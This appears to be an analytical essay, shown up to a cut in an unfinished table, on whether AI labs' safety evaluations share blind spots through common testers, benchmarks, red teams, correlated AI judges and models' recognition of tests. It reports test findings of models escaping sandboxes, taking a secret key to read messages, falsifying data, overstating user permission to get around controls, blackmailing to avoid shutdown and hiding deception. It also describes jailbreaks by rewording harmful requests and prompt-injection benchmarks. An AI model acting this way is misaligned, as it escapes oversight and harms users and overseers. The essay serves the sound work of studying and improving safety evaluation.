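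Short deadlines affect many evaluators at once. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. A tester with time for only 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this at least once. Evaluators with different methods may all miss a rare flaw if none of them has time for enough runs.

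Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* explains why such limits are common. Some testers get days with a model instead of weeks, and many must share a single connection with a cap on its use. New tests are also expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp considered building a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, but to do so responsibly it would have had to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, so they must stay on good terms with them. This gives different evaluators a similar reason not to press for more time or better access.

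### Beyond Anthropic and OpenAI

There is less evidence that other developers use the same evaluators. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared outside testing at eight companies. OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, including AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research and METR. Google DeepMind described the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a mix of civil society and commercial organisations, but did not name them. Its own experts then reviewed the results, rated how severe the harms were and wrote the reports. xAI, which develops the Grok models, also reported outside tests without naming the testers.

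The Chinese company Z.ai worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to a government ministry. None of the Western companies named it as a tester. The comparison records no mention of outside testing for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Meta's Llama 4. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind and Meta, so the labs that share evaluators probably include more than Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do not visibly include the Chinese developers.

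The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks, with some exceptions. If few organisations have the necessary expertise, more companies may hire the same ones.

### The same list of threats

The labs' concerns overlap more than their testing methods do. Google DeepMind's outside testers examined autonomous systems, cyberattacks, societal risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's outside testers covered biological and cyber threats, automated AI research and deception. Z.ai reported outside tests of cyberattacks and of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. Regulation encourages this similarity. Anthropic uses a single framework for assessing major risks to comply with both California's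 law on frontier AI and the European code.

Accidents also draw the labs' attention to the same threat. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. The incident centered on difficult ExploitGym problems, so OpenAI later planted the extra flags. AISI based its Astra scenario on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card has a section on cyberattacks outside the assigned task, and its Mythos 5.2 card has one on publishing harmful content where programmers download software.

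For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from reaching other systems. Most of the problems could only be solved by escaping the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, the model used passwords or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had its own reason to test for this flaw, since its agents had also escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were soon looking for it in several ways. That makes them more likely to catch it if it returns, but does not help them find a flaw that has not yet caused an incident.

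### Evidence that testing is fragmented

In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and concluded that the field's main problem is fragmentation. Only seven are in the "Popular" tier, for benchmarks that have become community standards or have many citations. Benchmarks that report the same kind of score often measure different things. A "safety score" might measure how well a model withholds forbidden information in one benchmark and how safely it answers medical questions in another. If labs chose their tests independently from such a varied collection, they would seldom choose the same ones.

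However, the catalogue doesn't record how often labs run the tests it lists, so every lab could still rely on the same few. Many of the benchmarks also have the same limits. Of the 195, 165 are only in English, so a lab that switched benchmarks would usually still leave other languages untested. Solanke finds that the best-known benchmarks concentrate on familiar risks and ones that researchers have long been able to measure. Some report several scores from almost the same procedure, which makes the results look more varied than they are.

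Poor maintenance may also push labs towards the same tests. The catalogue classes the code of 137 benchmarks as stale, and a lab that cannot easily run an obscure test may choose a popular one instead. AdvBench, an early collection of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations despite appearing only as a preprint. A citation does not mean that someone ran the test, but probably few of the 195 benchmarks have influenced later work as much.

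### The tests that labs keep to themselves

The tests that each lab builds from its own data are better evidence against heavy overlap, because rivals could copy the ideas but not the data. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house. In one of them, CoBench, the model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, records and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. OpenAI tests how models respond to difficult requests taken from real conversations with its users. For a jailbreak test, it had AI models write the attacks, and half of the attacks came from a model that had played no part in creating Astra's training data.

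Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some of the card's main results depend on private methods or on settings that outsiders cannot use, and that this is common across the industry. This secrecy makes labs less likely to be using identical tests, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether the labs' tests have the same gaps.

Separately built tests can still resemble each other. To see how Astra might behave at work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that it had earlier given to AI agents and had Astra continue each one from the same point. An automated monitor found serious misconduct in 34 of them, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service to read Slack messages. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos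 5.1 and found rare cases where the model worked around safety controls to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed.

Both labs found models overstepping their permission to get a job done. The models may really share this flaw, or the labs may have found it because both were examining records of office and software work. Neither search would be likely to reveal a flaw that appears mainly in, say, long conversations with lonely people.

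To estimate how much detection comes from sources the labs share, outsiders would need to know what first revealed each flaw. The cards give this for some flaws. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, and that an outside tester noticed the model had used a sandbox weakness to read files it should not have been able to reach. If several labs published full lists of this kind, researchers could begin to estimate the overlap.

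## How one benchmark can miss the same flaw in every model

A benchmark tests every model in the same way, so every lab that runs it has the same gaps in its results. These gaps can come from the choice of scenarios, the test settings, the grading or the pass mark.

### Scenarios that the designers left out

A benchmark can include only the dangers that its designers thought of and had the resources to simulate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that test whether AI agents act safely. Only five use a high-fidelity environment. Four of these run real tools inside isolated containers, and one uses live websites. Only three of the 40 measure latent dispositions, which are tendencies that a model might act on if it had the chance. None tracks how a model's safety changes over extended interaction, and none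 is designed mainly to check whether a model behaves the same way when a tester rewords the task.

One missing scenario concerns memory. When an agent works on a long job, its working memory fills up, and software summarises the earlier part of the job to make room. The summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions, but they found no benchmark that tests for this. Every agent with a limited memory eventually needs such summaries, so several labs' products could have the flaw, and each lab could run all 40 benchmarks without finding it.

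A benchmark with many test items can still have narrow coverage. When Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed the near-duplicates from AdvBench for *Intent Laundering*, only 207 of its 520 harmful requests remained. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the common safety datasets typically have between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, most of them short, in English and limited to a single exchange. Such prompts give a lab little evidence about how its model behaves an hour into a conversation.

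Users may not notice these limits. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks, not all of them about safety, for ways they could mislead people who rely on the scores. For 16 of them, the designers had done nothing about the risk that the test items covered only part of the task as defined.

### Settings that hide the behaviour

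Even a well-chosen scenario may not provoke the flaw if the test differs from ordinary use. Beyer and colleagues tried one jailbreak method on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable software settings. The method succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time when the model had a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 47% of the time without one.

Most jailbreak tests also have the model pick the most probable word at each step, whereas chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 2% of the time. The test will probably record a harmless answer, and repeating the test will produce the same one. Another lab whose model has the same tendency will get the same reassuring result.

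An agent's lack of skill can also hide a flaw. Some agents resist an attack only because they cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. The WASP paper, which introduces a benchmark for agents that browse the web, calls this "security by incompetence". If several labs' agents become more skilled at about the same time, the weakness could appear in all of them at once, after they had all passed the benchmark.

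### Graders and pass marks

Of the 40 agent benchmarks, 28 grade by fixed rules. InjecAgent, for example, tests for indirect prompt injection by checking whether the agent uses the tool that the planted instructions call for. An agent that does harm in some other way passes, whichever company built it. AI judges can recognise more kinds of harm, but they often disagree. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. When several labs use the same judge, its mistakes affect all of their results.

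A low pass mark can hide a flaw that the grader has recorded. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, and its judges rate how serious each violation is. Violations rated 1 or 2 do not count towards the headline violation rate, so an agent could commit a minor violation in every scenario and still have a rate of zero. Averages can also hide a cluster of failures. A model that answers 196 of 200 requests safely scores 98%, even if all four failures concern the same weapon.

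A second benchmark for the same flaw can give a very different result. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks, two of which, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test resistance to prompt injection. Ten of the models, from seven developers, resisted all 50 InjecAgent attacks. On AgentDojo, attacks on the same ten models succeeded between 50% and 100% of the time, so anyone who used only InjecAgent would have missed the flaw in all ten.

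The AgentDojo figures need checking, however. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst possible score, while Grok 4.20, which did worst on two of the other benchmarks, did best. Li and colleagues argue that this is because highly capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, and they point out that the models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's five settings. But the rankings would also agree across settings if someone had accidentally reversed the scores.

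Li and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a common suite of eight to ten benchmarks. The suite would cover more than any single benchmark, but labs that used only this suite would still have the same gaps in their testing.

### Harmful requests without the alarming words

Golchin and Wetter provide the strongest measurement of a gap that affects many models at once. They noticed that the requests in AdvBench and in HarmBench, a similar collection, often contain phrases that make their bad purpose obvious, such as "without getting caught". People with harmful aims rarely write like that. Golchin and Wetter had the requests reworded to remove the alarming language while keeping the intent and details, and tested ten models on both versions. They repeated the test with a third collection, StrongREJECT, which they had not used to develop the rewording.

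| Collection | Requests | Average compliance, original wording | Average compliance, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The models came from eight developers: Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7), xAI (Grok 4), Meta (Llama 3.3 70B), Alibaba (Qwen2.5 7B), Z.ai (GLM 5.1) and Moonshot (Kimi K2). Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7 in the StrongREJECT test.

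Rewording the AdvBench requests greatly increased compliance in all ten models, not only on average. Compliance ranged from 0% to 18% on the original requests and from 80% to 96% on the reworded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with none of the original requests but with 96% of the reworded ones, the highest rate of any model. A lab that relied on the original requests would have concluded that this model was among the safest of the ten.

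GPT-5.1 graded the answers. It counted an answer to an original request as compliance if the answer was unsafe. An answer to a reworded request also had to be of practical use for the original harmful purpose. The rise in compliance therefore doesn't come from a looser standard for the reworded requests.

However, GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and graded the answers. If it tended to mistake harmless answers for compliance with the original intent, it would overstate compliance for all ten models. Golchin and Wetter compared its grades with those of human raters to check for this. The reworded requests also differed from the originals in more than vocabulary, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from the alarming words alone. Most of the models were well behind the leading ones by the end of 2026, and the researchers ran those with adjustable reasoning at low or no reasoning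 effort, so newer models may cope better.

Golchin and Wetter also argue that the labs' internal tests probably have the same weakness, since the labs had judged these models reasonably safe. The labs' judgment is weaker evidence, because a lab may know that disguised requests can fool its model and release it anyway. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. Those in industry said that their safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to establish what the industry does, but they are a reason not to assume that a gap in AdvBench is also a gap in every lab's private tests.

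### What remains after the labs fix what they find

Shared benchmarks also influence which flaws survive. Suppose several labs' models share 100 flaws, and a shared benchmark can detect 80 of them. The labs fix 72 of those 80, leaving 28 flaws, of which the benchmark can detect only eight. The undetectable share has risen from 20% to 71%, although the labs have added no new flaws and their models are much safer. If the labs fix the last eight too, every model gets a perfect score and still has the same 20 flaws. This can happen without any cheating, because the labs are fixing the flaws that the benchmark detects. Debugging two programs with the same tests similarly tends to leave the same faults in both.

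The result is worse if some fixes only teach the models to pass the test. If half of the 72 fixes do this, 64 flaws remain instead of 28, but the benchmark still detects only eight. The value of a good score therefore depends on whether the fixes also work outside the benchmark.

### Fixes that worked only on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a flaw that its tests had revealed in models from several companies. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

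They then improved the examples so that the assistant more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice, which reduced the rate to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much training text reduced it to about 1%. Yet training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the score had improved much more than the model's general conduct.

Training on a different kind of example did carry over. In these examples, the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI has no temptation of its own to resist. This training produced the same improvement on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. The researchers think such examples teach ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

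Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released Anthropic model, received some of the narrower training. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training examples it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models, which did not receive that training. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments because the later models also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues warn that narrow training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

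Beyer and colleagues describe a similar result with R2D2, a model trained to resist one automated jailbreak method. R2D2 also held up fairly well against other methods that try to force a model to begin its answer with a set phrase, but it remained vulnerable to a method that depends less on such phrases.

### Fixes that carried over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to correct ten known flaws in small open models. The flaws included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user). For each flaw, the agents tried to improve scores on several public benchmarks at once, without seeing the test examples. The researchers held back another test that the agents did not know about.

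The highest-scoring method improved the result on the held-out test for all ten flaws. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also reduced misbehaviour in Petri audits for almost every flaw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. If labs always corrected flaws this way, most of the 72 fixes in the example would be real.

These gains depended on using more than one benchmark. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On two other benchmarks for the same flaw, the gap shrank by 2.0% on one and grew by 11.9% on the other. Three further teams each optimised a different jailbreak benchmark and improved their score on it, but their average result on the benchmarks they had not used barely changed.

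Optimising for one benchmark also rewarded refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed a separate check for over-refusal closed 28.6%. Without such a check, a lab could easily choose a higher-scoring method and end up with a model that is less useful and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

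Higher scores did not always mean better conduct, even with several benchmarks. For deception, a mid-ranked method did about as well in Petri audits as the top-ranked one, scoring 5.4 against 5.7 on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two flaws, too few to say where the benefit levels off. But the first improvements may well have removed much of the flaw, while the last ones mainly fitted the test.

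The two studies can be reconciled. Fixes failed to carry over both when Kutasov and colleagues trained on one type of scenario and when the agents' methods targeted a single benchmark. Broader training and several dissimilar benchmarks gave better results, presumably because a model cannot satisfy many different tests with one superficial change.

However, Chen and colleagues checked for the same ten flaws that the agents were trying to correct. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was a reserved part of a benchmark that the agents had already optimised. The instructions for the Petri audits were also to create new scenarios that would provoke the behaviour the benchmarks measure. The experiment shows that a fix can work on new instances of a known flaw, but it gives no evidence about the 20 flaws that the benchmark in the example cannot detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge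 that their agents have nothing to optimise when a flaw is so new or rare that no one has built a benchmark for it.

Imperfect measures need not stop progress. Beyer and colleagues point out that image generators improved rapidly even though critics found the standard measures of image quality biased and at odds with human judgement. Users could see when a picture was bad and reject it whatever its score, but they have much less evidence of a latent flaw in a language model.

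### Benchmarks that stay the same

New scenarios would make the remaining flaws detectable, but designers seldom add them. Old test items also become less useful once they are public, because they can end up in the text that labs use to train new models. McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on how well their design protects them from becoming less reliable over time. AILuminate scored 75, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. The other 24 scored 28 or less, and six of them scored zero. Experts judged the safeguards rather than measuring any decline in reliability, and some of those experts had helped to create AILuminate.

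Of the five developers whom Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published, because he believed a test prompt remains valid only until its author shares it. The other four had made no updates since publication and planned none. They cited the cost and the lack of incentives, and one said he did not know whether anybody was using his benchmark.

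## How far different red teams and auditing models find different flaws

Red teams and auditor models can try something new when an attack fails, so they can find flaws that a fixed benchmark leaves out. But their searches become similar when testers start from the same list of threats, copy known attacks or rely on similar AI models. Two labs that tested each other's models in 2025 got partly different results, while studies of AI judges show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

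### How a red team works

The organiser of a red-teaming exercise usually chooses which harms to look for, recruits people and gives them limited time with the model. Someone then scores their conversations and passes the successful attacks to the developer. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early exercise that produced 38,961 attacks. Participants wrote down the goal of each attack and rated its success. By their ratings, about 35% of the attacks worked. A separate AI model also scored the conversations for harmlessness.

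A red team's instructions strongly affect what it finds. *STAR* (2024) gave red-teamers detailed instructions to probe for gender stereotypes and racial bias, and these became the most common topics in the conversations. They were not the most common topics in exercises with broader instructions. Detailed instructions can therefore direct red-teamers to a neglected subject, but labs that give similar instructions will tend to get similar findings.

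Automated red-teaming can also inherit limits from older data. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of current practice, points out that the classifiers used to recognise offensive answers were trained on existing datasets, which cover only some kinds of offence. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that scores an attack's novelty by its distance from known examples and counts how many of six threat categories the attacks reach. This scoring encourages new attacks, but finding a harm outside the six categories does not raise the coverage score.

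Labs also hire some of the same testers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo had earlier tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR has worked on incidents at both companies. However, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider with access like an employee's.

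Separate contractors may search for flaws in similar ways if they use the same AI model. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations can therefore share blind spots even if they have different staff, managers and funding.

### How an automated audit works

Petri and similar programs start from seed instructions that a person writes. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), a report on Anthropic's exchange of tests with OpenAI, also describes an auditor that worked without seeds. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to look for situations in which a model might behave badly and let it decide what to try. Each investigation took about 100 turns and half an hour, and they ran 50 on each of six models.

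The auditor had broad instructions covering a model's behaviour, character and judgement, yet it kept returning to one kind of flaw. Its main findings for all six models were prompts that drew out harmful information, usually under the pretext of education, role play or creative writing. It did adapt when an approach failed. In one investigation, it first tried to get lock-picking instructions by insisting that it did not want them, then asked for help with a realistic video game.

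More runs of the same tests might never reveal a different kind of flaw. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes such gaps in the evidence from those that more data can close.

Changing how the auditor worked affected the results. In most of the tests that used seed instructions, OpenAI's o3 model did as well as Anthropic's models or better. It had no such advantage when the auditor worked without seeds, although Claude models did the auditing in both cases.

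### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI's models were the general-purpose GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported results for its own models, so two separately built test suites covered the same six models. We can therefore use the results to study how much the two labs' findings overlap, although neither lab designed the exchange for that purpose.

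Anthropic relied mainly on open-ended audits. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual safety training conducted the audits, starting from 250 seed instructions, and Claude also judged the conversations. Anthropic added hand-built scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or sabotage.

OpenAI relied more on prepared prompts. Its main jailbreak test asked each model 60 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT in about 20 variations. OpenAI (2025) also used 13 simulated tasks it designed with Apollo Research to see whether a model would cheat and lie about it. In one task, an agent gets a restricted tool only by promising not to use it, then faces a situation where using it would bring a much better outcome.

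| Behaviour | Anthropic's results | OpenAI's results |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often too willing; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the easiest to jailbreak |
| Deception | No scores, because the auditor and judge handled the scenarios poorly | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |
| Unnecessary refusal | Most common in o3, at about 4% of conversations | Most common in the Claude models, which refused up to 70% of factual questions |
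| Encouraging delusional beliefs | Present in all models, most often Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 | No test in the exchange |
| Inventing facts | No dedicated test | More common in o3 and o4-mini than in the Claude models |

Both suites revealed the most obvious weakness, the general-purpose GPT models' willingness to help with harmful requests. But on refusals, each lab's tests made the other lab's models look overcautious. Anthropic tested requests that seemed dangerous, and o3 sometimes refused harmless security work. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up, and the Claude models often declined to answer rather than risk a mistake. Either suite alone would have given a misleading picture of which models refuse too much.

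There is less evidence that the exchange showed either lab a serious flaw it had not suspected. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, including sycophancy and help with misuse. It described the tests for whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and expressions of spirituality and gratitude as exploring less familiar ground. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught Anthropic about its models' limitations, but did not say which of those limitations were new. Both labs may have benefited as much from new test scenarios as from learning of new flaws.

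The models' own weaknesses also only partly overlapped. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer, then tried to talk it into doing so. The most effective prompt, a calm request from a supposed fellow tutor, worked on all but one of the seven model versions. Of the two best performers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning tended to accept claims that the rules had changed, while o3 was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or kindness. A lab that tested only its own model would have found only one of these weaknesses.

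Both suites probably still missed some flaws because each lab had built its tests around its own models. OpenAI's human red-teamers found many of its prompts by attacking OpenAI models, and OpenAI developed most of its deception tasks against its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. Such tests are good at detecting whether a rival's model has the same flaws, but are less likely to reveal a flaw that only the rival's model has.

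Deception was a particular gap in the tests. Anthropic's auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios it needed, and the judge lost track of the consequences of the tested model's actions. The researchers also could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI tested for some kinds of deception with its 13 tasks and noticed that Opus 4 often deceived without mentioning deception in its reasoning, which would make it harder to monitor. But both labs could easily have missed a form of deception outside those tasks.

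The exchange was an early trial, and both companies' models and tests have changed a lot since. Mint described a second exchange as under negotiation in September 2026, but it may never take place. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported the same month that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran its own simulations on models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. This testing went only one way, so a gap in Anthropic's scenarios would affect the results for all six.

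### AI models that make the same mistakes

Since AI models now do much of the auditing and judging, it matters whether models from different companies overlook the same things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

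Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than by chance. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even after accounting for models from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone shows little. Their measure corrects for this:

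similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The similarity score is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher similarity scores.

Models also tend to judge similar models leniently. In a separate experiment, nine judge models marked answers from 39 models without access to the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate. A judge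 that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models are similar.

A grader can also score a model's answers wrongly when their style is unfamiliar. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI's automated grader made the Claude models look easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could disguise discrimination against certain tenants. Opus 4 recommended lawful criteria that apply to everyone, and the grader marked the answer as a failure because it wasn't a plain refusal.

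Studies from 2026 tested whether a panel of judges solves the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

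effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different ones. How much people disagreed about an item, which Kohli used as a measure of difficulty, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

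Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to judge which of two answers was better. On a general benchmark, the models were right 92% of the time on average, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At that correlation, when one judge is wrong, another is wrong about 72% of the time, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. Some of the overlap may come from incorrect labels in the datasets, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong label.

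Hossain and colleagues made their panel more varied by adding five weaker, small open models to six leading ones, which doubled the effective number of judges on the general benchmark from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right slightly less often than the three leading models on that benchmark (91.5% against 93.3%), but it did better on the safety dataset (71.3% against 68.0%). The best mixture therefore depends on the task, as it did for the students who looked for faults in railway programs.

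Even a different kind of AI judge may make most of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a specialised judging system. The data could not distinguish between possible causes, including similar training and unclear scoring rules.

These studies are strong evidence that judges from different companies share mistakes, but they used questions with known answers. None measured whether auditor models from different companies would generate the same scenarios or omit the same ones.

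### Estimating what two testers missed

Researchers can use the overlap between two testers' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations with a similar method called capture-recapture, in which they mark some fish, release them and check what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose that tester A finds 40 flaws, tester B finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. B has found 24 of A's 40, or 60%. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, B's 30 flaws are 60% of the total, which is therefore

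40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Tester A has found 40 flaws and tester B has found 30, including 24 that A also found, so together they have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46. If there are about 50 flaws in total, about four remain. The large overlap does not show that the testers searched alike. A found 80% of the 50 flaws and B found 60%, so even if they searched independently, we would expect both to find 48% of the flaws, or 24.

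Now suppose there are 20 more flaws that neither tester could find, perhaps because they use the same judge model. Their results would be the same, and the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 70, and 24 flaws would remain undetected instead of four.

The estimate is also too low when flaws are merely hard to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, each lab missed 10% of the 900 easy ones and 90% of the 100 hard ones. Each of two labs would find 820 flaws on average, and both would find 730 of the same ones. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of about 921. Together the labs have found 910, so the estimate leaves about 11 undiscovered, when the actual number is 90, including 81 hard ones.

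The formula can instead overestimate the number of undiscovered flaws if testers divide up the work. If the two labs in the 2025 exchange had counted their findings, the overlap would have been small partly because OpenAI tested for invented facts and Anthropic for sycophancy. The formula would then have suggested many undiscovered flaws whether or not they existed. The result also depends on what counts as one flaw. Two labs that both report "sycophancy" may have found the same problem or several different ones.

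### What another tester still adds

Searches that partly overlap are still useful. If A and B are labs whose models share these flaws, exchanging lists would tell A about six more flaws and B about sixteen, whether the true total is 50 or 70.

Defenders of red-teaming also point out that experts do more than repeat known attacks. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system. The UK institute's work supports this view, since it found that Astra would attack targets outside its task after OpenAI's own test had found no such attacks. People may also add more variety than another AI model would. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth four to six independent judges, about twice the figure for the panel of nine models, though this assumed that the people were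 interchangeable.

But experts can adapt only to what they notice. A red-teamer who sees a refusal knows to try another attack, but may not notice an invented figure that looks right.

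## When models recognise the test

Two labs can write different tests and still miss the same flaw if their models recognise both as tests. A model might notice an unlikely story, a company that doesn't exist or a tool that returns suspiciously tidy data. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a blackmail scenario, a coding task and an automated audit can all give reassuring results for the same reason. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, could therefore be a shared cause of missed flaws. Adding scenarios would not help much if the new ones also looked like tests.

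Test awareness can hide a flaw from every lab only if models from several labs recognise tests and behave better when they do. Researchers have good evidence that models recognise many tests, but studies conflict on how this affects behaviour, and few compare models from different labs.

### How much recognition would hide a flaw

Suppose five labs' models have the same flaw. Each model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If each lab runs 1,000 tests on its own model, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour depends on how many tests the models recognise.

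| Share of tests recognised | Chance that one lab sees nothing | Chance that all five labs see nothing |
|---|---|---|
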